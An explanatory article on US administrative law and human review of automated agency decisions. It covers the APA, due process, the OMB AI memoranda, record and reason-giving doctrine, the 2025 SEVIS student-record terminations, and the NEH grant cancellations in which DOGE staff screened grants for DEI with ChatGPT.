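# Human review of automated government decisions in US administrative law: the Administrative Procedure Act, the 2022 AI Bill of Rights and the OMB memoranda

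## How federal agencies decide, and where a human can be required

US federal agencies use software, some of it artificial intelligence (AI), to help decide who gets a disability payment, a research grant, a visa or medical coverage, and who owes a tax penalty. No general US statute gives the people affected a right to have a human decide. Administrative law, which governs how agencies use their powers, imposes older and narrower duties. An agency must act through authorized officials, give reasons, keep a record of what it considered and, usually, defend the result in court. Since 2020, Congress and three presidential administrations have added rules about AI itself, but most of them bind agencies without giving the public any rights to enforce. How much human review a person can insist on therefore varies by program.

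### Rules and individual decisions

The central statute is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which sets how federal agencies make rules and decide cases, and how courts review them. Its broad definition of "agency", as given in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, covers "each authority of the Government of the United States" except Congress, the courts, the territories, the District of Columbia and some others. This includes the Social Security Administration, the Internal Revenue Service and the Department of Veterans Affairs, but not state Medicaid offices, even though federal money pays for much of their work. People who challenge a state Medicaid office's software have to rely on the Constitution, the Medicaid statute or state law.

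In rulemaking, an agency makes a general rule, usually after publishing a proposal and taking public comments. In adjudication, an agency makes a decision about a particular person or entity, such as whether to grant a licence or deny a pension. The APA defines adjudication as a leftover category. A federal appeals court described it as "virtually any agency action that is not rulemaking" (quoted in Harrington and Sheffner's 2021 overview for Congress, *Informal Administrative Adjudication*).

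Due process is the constitutional requirement that government follow fair procedures before it takes life, liberty or property. Two Supreme Court cases about taxes in Denver show when it requires a hearing. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Court held that the city had violated due process by charging the residents of one district a particular tax without an oral hearing. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), the Court found no violation when two state boards raised the valuation of every taxable property in Denver without a hearing. It distinguished *Londoner* because the tax in that case had fallen on a small number of people, each on individual grounds. Scoring software is hard to classify under this distinction because it applies the same formula to everyone but gives each person a separate score.

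### Most decisions happen without a trial

Formal adjudication resembles a trial and applies when a statute calls for a hearing "on the record" or expressly invokes the APA's hearing provisions. The parties present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, the decision may rest only on the hearing record, and the adjudicator must write findings and conclusions. An administrative law judge generally presides, and the agency's investigators and prosecutors may not supervise that judge. Harrington and Sheffner report that there were 1,931 such judges in March 2017, of whom 1,655 worked for the Social Security Administration. The drafters of these provisions clearly assumed that a person would preside.

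Everything else is informal adjudication, which covers the vast majority of federal decisions about individuals. Its procedures vary widely. Hearings on discrimination complaints by federal employees include witnesses and the exchange of evidence, much like a court case. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, no government lawyer opposes the claimant, and the adjudicator must help develop the claim. The State Department handles millions of visa applications a year through short interviews with few procedural protections.

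*The Rediscovered Stages of Agency Adjudication* (2022) argues on historical grounds that the APA codified two stages of a single process, rather than a main track and a lesser "informal" one. On this account, examinations, inspections and conferences resolve most cases in the first stage, and the few that remain move to the second because a hearing is required. Under either view, most people's cases end before anything resembling a hearing, and tools that sort or score applications are used in that early part of the process.

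Few procedural rules apply there by default. Section 555 of the APA (5 U.S.C. § 555) lets a party appear with or without a lawyer and requires the agency to finish within a reasonable time. An agency that denies a written request must give prompt notice with a brief statement of its grounds, unless it is affirming an earlier denial or the reason is obvious. Section 555 gives no right to rebut unfavourable evidence. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV* (1990), the Supreme Court held that where due process does not apply and the agency's own statute prescribes no procedure, a court may not require more procedure than the APA does. In such cases, a judge cannot order a caseworker to review a file just because the judge thinks one should have.

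### Human responsibility without a right to a human

The APA does not mention computers or provide a general right to a human decision. Its duties apply equally whether an agency uses a spreadsheet formula or a large language model. Human responsibility follows from four of those duties.

An agency may issue an order only within the powers that Congress delegated to it, and the statute behind a program commonly gives the decision to a named officer. Somebody must therefore hold the authority, even when that officer has passed it to a subordinate (subdelegation). The agency must also be able to explain its decision, and it must have an administrative record, meaning the materials that its decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. A court can usually review the decision under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, checking whether the agency considered the relevant matters and explained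 itself rationally.

These duties make it risky for an agency to let software decide alone, but they do not forbid it. An agency with clear authority, a well-documented system and a sound explanation for each result might satisfy all four with very little human attention to any one case. Congress has also curtailed court review of some immigration and prison decisions, and courts cannot review matters that the law commits to an agency's discretion.

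### Which rules bind, and who can use them

In American law, the Constitution ranks above statutes, and a regulation is valid only if a statute authorises it. A valid regulation has the force of law and binds the agency that made it until the agency changes it by proper procedure.

Presidential instruments rank lower and apply mostly within the government. An executive order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress delegated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. Memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which carries out the president's policies for the government's internal operations, rank below executive orders. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, call the two OMB memoranda on AI "binding guidance" for agencies. (Friedler helped write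 the 2022 white paper that preceded them and contributed to the earlier memorandum, so is not a detached observer.) The memorandum now in force, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), states in a footnote that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public".

The 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House white paper, has the least legal force of any document in this field. According to its disclaimer, quoted in a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, the Blueprint is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy" and creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States.

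| Source | Example | Does it bind agencies? | Can a person invoke it in court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Due Process Clause of the Fifth Amendment | Yes | Yes, if life, liberty or property is at stake |
| Statute | The APA; the law that creates a benefit | Yes | Usually, unless Congress has closed off review |
| Regulation | An agency's published eligibility rules | Yes, until the agency changes them | Usually |
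| Executive order | Executive Order 13960 (2020) | Yes, within the president's powers | Generally not |
| OMB memorandum | The 2025 memorandum | Yes | Not directly |
| White House white paper | The 2022 Blueprint | No | No |

Most of the detailed instructions about AI and human oversight are in the lower half of the table. The sources an applicant can use to challenge a decision in court are in the upper half, and most of them are older and more general.

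### One application, three places for a person

In an invented case, Ruth Keller, a warehouse worker with a damaged spine, applies for a monthly allowance under an imaginary federal disability program. The agency runs her medical file through software that scores the claim and drafts a letter. A person might make the decision, check it before it takes effect, or hear her appeal.

Suppose the program's statute reads "the Secretary shall determine" who is eligible. The Secretary cannot read every file, so claims examiners read them instead. If an examiner reads Ruth's records, considers the score as one item among several and reaches a conclusion, a human has made the decision. If the agency has set the software to reject every claim that scores below a threshold, and sends the letter before anyone opens the file, no human has decided Ruth's case, though officials did choose the threshold.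 Whether the agency may work that way depends largely on the wording of the program's statute and regulations.

The agency might instead have the software draft a denial that an examiner must approve before it goes out. This counts as human review before the decision takes effect only if the examiner has the power to change the result. A statute, a regulation or the agency's own policy may require such review, and the 2025 memorandum adds oversight duties for "high-impact" AI, which broadly means AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people.

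A check of this kind can also weaken other safeguards. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised other agencies on AI in federal hiring. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that OPM generally does not consider AI output a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the underlying data and reasoning before accepting what the AI helped to produce. The use then falls outside the high-impact category, so the agency does not have to do the testing, impact assessment and monitoring required for that category. If Ruth's agency adopted the same view, her examiner's approval would count as the human check and would also excuse the agency from testing the software behind the draft. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected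 that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still be exempt from the safeguards. OPM's position is sound if examiners work through the evidence themselves, but an examiner with a long queue and a finished draft on the screen may not.

Ruth's denial comes with a short statement of reasons. Her program's rules let her ask for reconsideration, and a different official reviews her file, which now includes a letter from her surgeon. Because this human review happens after the decision has taken effect, Ruth has no allowance while she waits, and nobody looks again unless she asks. An earlier check would avoid both problems. If she loses again, she can go to court, where the judge will normally review whether the agency's explanation is sound on the record it had, rather than decide whether she is disabled. If the explanation is not sound, the judge will usually send the case back to the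 agency. Ruth would have a stronger constitutional claim if the agency had cut off an allowance she was already receiving, because due process protects existing benefits more securely than those a person only hopes to get.

The law seldom requires a person in all three places. If its statute allows, an agency can leave the first decision almost entirely to software and have people handle the appeals.

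### From 1946 to 2026

- June 11, 1946: the date of the APA, whose text the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) now carries in title 5.
- December 2020: President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, on principles for the government's own use of AI, and Congress passed the AI in Government Act, which told OMB to write guidance for agencies.
- 2022: the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint in October. In December Congress repeated its instruction to OMB, which had still not produced the guidance.
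- October 2023: President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told OMB to set minimum practices, the safeguards that an agency must apply to AI affecting people's rights or safety.
- March 28, 2024: OMB issued its first memorandum on agencies' use of AI, M-24-10.
- April 3, 2025: OMB replaced it with M-25-21. Friedler and Selbst were struck less by the changes than by how much survived, including the rule that an agency must meet the minimum practices or stop using the system.

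OMB appears not to have replaced the 2025 memorandum by July 2026, based on the White House list of OMB memoranda. The changes that year came mostly from individual agencies. They included OPM's advice on hiring and the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August. Under the guidance, an agency's use of an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record that the agency must preserve. One factor that can make the material a record is whether the agency relied on it to make a decision.

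A revised directive took effect at the Department of Homeland Security in September. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that the department's Chief AI Officer, who oversees its use of AI, may now waive any requirement in the directive, including the list of prohibited uses. A waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, so on paper it cannot override the OMB memorandum. The department's own additional prohibitions have much less protection from waiver. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, pointed out that a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public and no end date.

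An executive order of September 29, 2026 directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their official communications and other non-statutory documents. According to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, the order uses an existing statutory definition of AI and changes no statute, though it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose legislative language. The OMB memoranda take their definition of AI from a 2018 defence act, so the new name does not change which systems they cover. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

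## Reasons and records when software shaped the decision

When Ruth Keller challenges her denial in court, section 706 of the APA requires the judge to overturn it if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. The judge must review the whole record or the parts that the parties cite. The agency identifies its grounds and files its record, and the court decides whether the explanation connects the facts to the result. Judges developed this test for officials who could explain their decisions. A score alone doesn't include reasons, so someone at the agency has to supply them in time.

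### Grounds given at the time

Ruth's letter satisfies section 555(e) if it briefly states the grounds for the denial. In *Tourus Records v. DEA* (2001), the Drug Enforcement Administration had refused to let a company contest a seizure without posting a bond, telling it only that its affidavit of poverty was "not adequately supported". The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, treated this as a conclusion rather than a reason. The agency still won because an internal memo written at the time explained the refusal. If Ruth's agency tells her that her claim "scored below the threshold", its letter resembles the DEA's, and it would need something like the DEA's memo to support it.

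The memo's date mattered because of *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a utility company's managers from benefiting from stock they bought during its reorganisation, because it said settled judicial principles of fairness required this. The Supreme Court disagreed, and refused to uphold the order on grounds the Commission had not relied on when it issued the order. The Commission later reached the same result with a fuller explanation, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947. Ruth could likewise win her case and then be denied again, with the reasons better explained.

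*Chenery* limits how an agency can use tools that estimate which inputs pushed a score up or down. The output of such a tool can be among the agency's reasons if the agency ran it on Ruth's file before the examiner signed. If the agency's lawyers run it after she sues, the court should disregard the output as a new justification.

Language models raise a different problem, since a fluent paragraph about Ruth's capacity to lift boxes may have little to do with what produced her score. Once an examiner signs that paragraph, it becomes the agency's stated ground, and the agency has to defend it. In *Automated Agencies* (2025), Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky criticise the online tools that agencies use to explain the law to the public, because these tools present unsettled or complicated law as simple. A drafting tool with the same tendency could commit an agency to a ground that its statute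 does not support.

### What belongs in the record

The modern law on the administrative record comes from *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). The Secretary of Transportation had approved a highway through a Memphis park without written findings, and the government defended the approval with affidavits prepared for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court rejected the affidavits as after-the-fact rationalisation and ordered review on the full record before the Secretary when he made the decision. If that record did not disclose his reasons, the trial judge could question the officials involved. When officials did make findings at the time of a decision, a court will inquire into their thinking only if the challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith.

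That fallback works less well with a model. An engineer can testify about how the agency built and tested it, but perhaps nobody can testify about why Ruth scored 41 instead of 55, so the documents matter more than usual. The record covers what decision-makers considered indirectly as well as directly, so there is a good argument that it should include material that the examiner never opened but that the agency relied on when it adopted the tool.

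| Material | Why it bears on review | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| The file as the software received it | A missing page or bad scan changes what the agency considered | Little, if the agency kept a copy |
| The score, the threshold and any flags | The examiner saw them, or the system acted on them | Little |
| The prompt, model version and settings | A prompt can contain the test that the agency applied | The agency may call it deliberative |
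| Validation and error tests | They support the claim that the score tracks the legal criterion | The examiner never saw them, or the vendor claims secrecy |
| The examiner's notes and corrections | They indicate whether a person weighed the evidence | The agency may call them deliberative |

The objection about deliberation has support in *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), where the D.C. Circuit held that documents reflecting an agency's internal deliberation before a decision are generally not part of the record. An official who asks a chatbot to test a half-formed argument has a fair claim to that protection. The claim is much weaker for a standing prompt that specifies which applications a model should reject, because such a prompt works like an instruction to staff. The parties in the humanities grants case, covered in the next section, also disputed what belonged in the record.

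An agency that overwrites model versions without saving them may be unable to reconstruct Ruth's score a year later, even if nobody meant to hide anything. The National Archives' 2026 guidance on preserving AI material concerns federal records law and does not bind a court deciding what the APA record should contain.

### From the score to the result

*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) sets the test for whether an agency's decision is arbitrary. The Reagan administration had revoked a rule requiring automatic seatbelts or airbags in new cars. The Supreme Court held the revocation arbitrary, chiefly because the agency had doubts about automatic belts but never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency fails the test if it relies on factors Congress did not intend, ignores an important aspect of the problem, contradicts its own evidence or gives an implausible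 explanation. It must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made".

A score can be one of the facts found, but whether it can justify the choice depends on the statute. If Congress told an agency to inspect the factories most likely to have accidents, "the model ranked this factory high" is almost a complete reason, provided the agency can show that the ranking predicts accidents. Under Ruth's statute, the agency must decide whether her injury prevents her from working. A low score might mean only that her file resembles files that examiners rejected in the past, and the agency would have to explain why that resemblance is evidence about her. If the agency's tests show that the tool agrees with expert examiners 92 percent of the time, that supports using the tool, but the judge cannot tell from that figure whether Ruth's case is among the other 8 percent or how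 the agency assessed her surgeon's letter.

Courts have reviewed agencies' scientific models for decades, and generally with deference. In *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983), the D.C. Circuit said that an agency must explain a model's assumptions and methodology and, if someone challenges the model, provide a full analytic defence. The same court has stepped in when the fit was poor:

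- In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), it rejected the use of a generic air-dispersion model for a chemical whose known behaviour did not match the model's assumptions.
- In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2001), it sent back growth projections for power plants after some states had already passed the levels projected for 2007.
- In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. FMCSA* (2007), it struck down parts of a rule on truckers' hours because the agency had not properly disclosed or explained its model of crash risk.

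These judges could review the models without understanding every equation, because they compared each one with something outside it, such as a chemical's physical properties or actual fuel use. A court could similarly compare a benefits model with later appeals. But these cases concerned general rules, and the challengers had enough money to hire their own modellers, whereas Ruth has one file and perhaps a legal aid lawyer.

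A person challenging an agency decision cannot count on seeing the underlying data. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a vocational expert told a Social Security judge that 240,000 bench-assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs existed nationally for someone with Michael Biestek's limitations. She said the figures came partly from her own surveys, which she declined to hand over because they contained confidential client information. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that her refusal did not automatically prevent her testimony from counting as substantial evidence, the fairly low standard for factual findings in such hearings. The judge could still hold the refusal against the expert in a particular case.

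An agency whose software vendor keeps its methods secret will cite *Biestek*, and the case does help, since a court is unlikely to reject a score for secrecy alone. But the comparison is imperfect because Biestek's lawyer could cross-examine the expert about her methods, and the majority assumed that such questioning would expose weak testimony. Most informal adjudication does not allow cross-examination, and a score could not be cross-examined in any case.

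An agency's explanation can fit the evidence and still not be the real reason for its decision. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure and had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court called the stated reason contrived and sent the matter back, although it thought the choice itself could have been reasonable. The precedent would apply to an agency that decided to cut off a group of recipients and then had software generate individual grounds. The precedent is hard to use, because the challengers in that case had emails and testimony from outside the original record, which courts rarely allow.

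*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the deference that courts had given since 1984 to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Courts now decide for themselves what the statute means. If Ruth's software treats "unable to work" as "unable to do any job, anywhere", a judge owes that reading no deference, whether an official or a programmer chose it. The decision did not change the deferential review of facts and policy, and in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) the Supreme Court reaffirmed that judges should give agencies wide latitude on predictive and scientific judgments. Judges therefore review a model's accuracy deferentially, but they decide for themselves the legal meaning of what it measures.

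### The dispute over machine learning

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr made the main case that existing law can accommodate government use of machine learning in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) and *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019). They distinguish information about what government is doing, which they call fishbowl transparency, from an explanation of why, which they call reasoned transparency. Machine learning finds patterns that predict an outcome without identifying its cause, so an agency usually cannot give a causal explanation for one score. Coglianese and Lehr think the agency need only explain what it designed the algorithm to achieve, what data it used and how it checked the results, and that courts, which already defer to agencies on complex science, should normally accept this.

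In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron argued that automated systems often leave no usable trail from the evidence to the decision, and that hearing officers trust computers too readily. She proposed that systems keep audit trails and that officers explain in detail any reliance on a computer's result. Congress gives agencies power because they have expertise and can respond flexibly to new facts. Citron and Ryan Calo argued in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that an agency therefore weakens the case for having that power when it hands decisions to a system its own staff cannot explain.

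David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho doubt that courts will see the important errors. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (2020), they point out that many tools choose whom to investigate, a decision that courts mostly decline to review, and that lawsuits over single cases are a poor way to detect a fault spread thinly across thousands. They propose prospective benchmarking, in which the agency has people decide a random sample of cases without the software and compares the results. Benchmarking would also give a court something to review, though the APA does not clearly require it.

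Coglianese and Alicia Lai answered in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022) that the fair comparison is with human officials, who are inconsistent and biased and cannot always explain their decisions either. This is persuasive about accuracy but less so as an answer to the legal objection, because an examiner who writes "the MRI shows no nerve damage" has given Ruth a reason she can refute with another MRI, whatever else influenced the examiner. Coglianese and Lehr's account is strongest where a statute calls for prediction across many cases, and weaker where it lists conditions that a particular person either meets or does not. In 2025, courts reviewed thousands of decisions about whether a person met such conditions, made with software far simpler than machine learning.

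### The student records of spring 2025

Foreign students in the United States usually hold F-1 status, which lets them stay while they study. This status is separate from the visa, which only lets them travel to the border and ask to enter. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), tracks these students in a database called SEVIS. In March and April 2025, ICE marked thousands of their records "terminated".

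The best account of how this happened is the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025). At the April 29 hearing, Judge Ana Reyes questioned Andre Watson, a senior DHS official, who said his staff had run just under 1.3 million names in batches through the National Crime Information Center. That database includes missing persons and people whom police arrested but prosecutors never charged. Between 10 and 20 federal employees, with contractors, spent two to three weeks on the work. They got over 16,000 hits, and after checking identities they sent just over 6,400 names to the State Department, which revoked over 3,000 visas. Watson agreed that thousands of students lost their records but gave no exact total. The Reason magazine article *Trump's Mass Cancellation of Student Visas* puts it at about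 4,700.

The judge used emails in the administrative record to work out the timing of one batch. DHS sent 735 names to the State Department at 4:58 p.m. on April 1. State replied at 3:35 p.m. the next day with one list of students who had valid visas and another of students who did not. It asked DHS to terminate only the second group's records. Fifteen minutes later, a DHS division chief ordered the termination of everyone's records.

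The plaintiff, Akshar Patel, was on the second list. His hit came from a reckless driving citation for speeding, which a court had dismissed and he had disclosed to the government at least twice. Watson said his staff had reviewed the hits case by case, sorting them by charge and outcome. Reyes was not convinced that anyone had asked whether Patel should remain in the country. "I think we can all agree it was arbitrary and capricious," she said, but she issued no ruling that day and pressed both sides to settle.

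Other judges did rule, but only on whether students were likely to win. In *Vyas v. Noem*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia applied *State Farm* in its May 8 *Memorandum Opinion & Order* to the case of a student two days from his master's degree. His only offence was a misdemeanour he had disclosed before he got his visa. The government argued that ending a SEVIS record did not end a student's status. The judge replied that, if so, the government had not explained why it terminated the record at all, since SEVIS exists to hold accurate information about students.

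In California, Judge Jeffrey White came closest to a ruling on individual consideration. His order of May 22, which Reason quotes at length, found that "the only individualized assessment made" was whether the person with a hit was also the person in SEVIS. He held that the students were likely to prove the terminations arbitrary, for want of a rational connection between facts and choice. (White attributed the fifteen-minute decision to the State Department. The emails read out before Reyes show that it was made at DHS.)

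The recorded reasons did not help the government. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2025), SEVIS listed the ground as a criminal records check "and/or" a revoked visa, so a student could not tell which one applied. Judge Rufe (2025), in *Doe No. 1 v. Noem*, found that officials had "obfuscated and obscured the reasons" over several hearings in Philadelphia. She also held that the department's own regulations did not include an arrest without a conviction as a ground. They require, for example, a conviction for a violent crime with a possible sentence of more than a year.

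Those regulations explain why individual consideration mattered. The APA has no general rule that officials must consider each person separately, but they cannot tell whether a student has a disqualifying conviction without looking at what the hit was for. The matching seems to have been fairly accurate. The government told Reyes that it had corrected 23 false matches found in a later quality check. An agency could have validated this software, published the error rate and still lost, because a correct match did not establish any legal ground for ending a student's status. Under Coglianese and Lehr's approach, a court would catch the fault only if it asked what the agency had validated the tool to decide. The judges here could easily see what went wrong, though, because a name search has no hidden weights and the emails were in the file.

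ICE began restoring the records in late April, after courts had issued dozens of temporary orders. Some judges considered that sufficient, including Judge Carl Nichols, who refused preliminary relief in three cases on May 5 because the students no longer faced irreparable harm, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Ozturk v. Noem*. White thought the government might terminate the records again, and barred it nationwide from reversing the reinstatements on grounds outside the regulations. He kept the nationwide scope that August in his *Order Granting, in Part, and Denying, in Part Motions to Stay* (2025), reasoning that the Supreme Court's recent limits on universal injunctions had left open the question of relief under the APA. But he let officials arrest students on new information unrelated to the terminations, and the *Order Modifying Preliminary Injunctions Following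 Limited Remand* (2025) added that change to the injunction in November.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump* still listed White's case as ongoing in July 2026. According to the American Institute of Physics's *Visa and immigration policy*, the mass terminations had not resumed by March 2026, but the State Department had declined to restore the visas it revoked. The department reported revoking 8,000 student visas in 2025, most of them after police encounters. It has not disclosed whether a database match alone is still enough to revoke a visa.

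## Who must make the decision, and the humanities grants case

Ruth's agency might keep a complete record, explain her score well and still lose because the wrong person made the decision. Her program's statute names the Secretary as the one who decides. Over ninety years, courts have worked out how far an official named in a statute can rely on other people. They have said much less about relying on software, so lawyers argue by analogy from cases about livestock examiners, state commissions, patent judges and a private company that does the calculations for a telephone fund.

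### The duty to consider the evidence

In the early 1930s the Secretary of Agriculture capped what agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling livestock. The statute required a "full hearing". An examiner took the evidence, and the agents alleged that the Secretary then signed the order without hearing or reading any of that evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear", and the Supreme Court held that an order made in the way the agents alleged would be invalid.

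Hughes still allowed an examiner to take the evidence and competent subordinates to sift and analyse it, as long as the official who decided then considered and appraised it. By that standard, an official may use software to summarise a file or find the relevant pages, but may not sign whatever it recommends without looking at the evidence behind the recommendation.

However, the rule applies only where the law requires a hearing, and most informal adjudication has no such requirement. The rule is also hard to enforce. By the time the stockyards dispute returned to the Supreme Court in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), lawyers had questioned the Secretary at length about how he studied the record and what he discussed with his staff. The Court said he should never have had to answer, because judges cannot be questioned about how they reach their decisions and officials deserve the same respect.

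Courts therefore presume that an official did the job properly, apart from the narrow exceptions in *Overton Park*. If Ruth suspects that her examiner approved eighty denials in an hour, she normally cannot ask him what he read. A system log of his approval times would help her, but she would first have to learn that it exists and persuade the judge to look at it.

### Who may preside at a formal hearing

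In formal adjudication, section 556(b) of the APA requires the person presiding when the agency takes evidence to be the agency itself (in practice its head), a member of the body that heads it, or an administrative law judge, unless another statute provides for a different board or employee. That person must be impartial and may withdraw from the case, and a party can file an affidavit alleging personal bias. Under section 554(d), the employee who took the evidence generally also writes the recommended or initial decision.

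Software cannot preside, because it is not on the list in section 556(b) and no agency could appoint it as an administrative law judge. But the section does not prevent a judge from using software to draft the decision. A judge who presides over the whole hearing and then signs a machine's draft without reading it has complied with the section, though not with the 1936 *Morgan* decision. Neither rule helps Ruth at the first stage of her claim, where an examiner works from papers without a hearing.

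### Passing the power on

Ruth's Secretary need not decide every claim in person. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the D.C. Circuit presumed that an official may delegate a power to a subordinate unless there is evidence that Congress wanted otherwise. It also presumed that an official may not delegate a power to an outsider unless Congress authorised it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had left state commissions to decide, in many markets, whether new telephone companies needed access to parts of the established companies' networks. The court struck this down because Congress had not authorised it. The court reasoned that responsibility becomes unclear when an agency gives decisions to bodies it does not control. An agency may still take facts and advice from outsiders, but it may not rubber-stamp their decisions under the guise of seeking advice.

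Coglianese and Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* that an algorithm is more like a measuring instrument than a subordinate or an outsider, and that it lacks the self-interest that makes courts wary of giving public power to private parties. Their argument is convincing when officials have chosen what the tool predicts and where the cut-off lies, but less so if Ruth's agency buys a scoring product whose vendor sets the cut-off and keeps the method secret. In that case, people outside the government, with interests of their own, have made the choice that decides her claim. The agency would have to argue that the score is only advice because an examiner approves it, which is hard to defend if the examiner approves every score.

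Two recent Supreme Court decisions are more favorable to that examiner. *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned administrative patent judges, who are appointed by the Secretary of Commerce and made the executive branch's final decisions on whether certain patents were valid. The Court held that only an officer appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate could have such a power. It therefore let the director of the Patent and Trademark Office, who is such an officer, review the judges' decisions. The director does not have to review all of them. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the director's discretion to do so was what mattered.

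*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service with money from telecommunications companies. Every quarter a private non-profit projects the fund's costs, and the FCC uses the projections to set what the companies must contribute. If the FCC takes no action within fourteen days of publishing the projections, they count as approved. A lower court had objected that the FCC barely checked them. The Supreme Court upheld the system six to three. It regarded the non-profit as an adviser because it worked under the FCC's rules and the FCC could change its projections.

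Under the 1936 *Morgan* decision, the result depends on what the official did. In *Arthrex* and *Consumers' Research*, it was enough that the official could have stepped in. An examiner who has the power to refuse but signs everything would fail under *Morgan* but probably pass under the later cases. An agency should be careful about relying on those later cases, because *Arthrex* was about who appoints officials, *Consumers' Research* was about projecting a fund's costs, and neither dealt with a statute that entitles a person to a judgment about their own circumstances.

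None of these cases covers an official who has the legal power to refuse but cannot use it in practice. That happened at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in 2025, and the evidence came out because of a dispute over documents.

### How the government chose the grants

Congress created the NEH in 1965 to support scholarship, museums, archives and public programs. The statute gives the power to award grants to a chairperson, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. Outside experts and NEH staff review applications first, and then the National Council on the Humanities, which consists of the chairperson and 26 private citizens, makes a recommendation. The chairperson may not approve or reject an application before receiving that recommendation, with exceptions for small grants and long delays. Cancellation was rare. Adam Wolfson, a senior official with about two decades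 at the agency, could recall only a couple of cancelled grants, where the recipients had not kept to the terms.

In the first three days of April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants worth over $100 million. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, lost $60,000 for a book about the theft of antiquities from a temple in 1962. She said the NEH had required her to take a year's leave to write it. She and others sued in New York, in a pair of cases known as *American Council of Learned Societies v. NEH*. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them on May 7, 2026. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* describes in detail how the cancellations happened.

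President Trump had ordered agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and for "gender ideology". In the first round of review, NEH staff themselves rated each grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable for its connection to these and related subjects.

On March 12, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) met the NEH's leaders. Trump had created DOGE, a White House unit, that January to cut spending. Fox and Cavanaugh were both in their twenties and had no experience in government or in managing grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

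Fox then went back to the grants that NEH staff had rated "not applicable". There were 1,162 of these, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026). This is one side's filing, but it cites the documents and testimony for each point. Fox gave ChatGPT each grant's description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be under 120 characters and start with "Yes" or "No", followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

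The descriptions were short summaries from the NEH's spreadsheet. Asked whether he and Fox had looked at the grant applications, Cavanaugh said, "We did not." They did not consult the projects' websites either. The judge listed some of the projects that ChatGPT linked to DEI:

| Project | Reason that ChatGPT gave |
|---|---|
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry influenced municipal officials |
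| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| Restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| Digital copies of Boston Pops radio concerts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
| A whaling museum's pavilion for a full-size whale skeleton | Visitors would have an "inclusive and impactful experience" |
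| A minor in medical humanities at Georgetown University | It improves the well-being of pre-health students |

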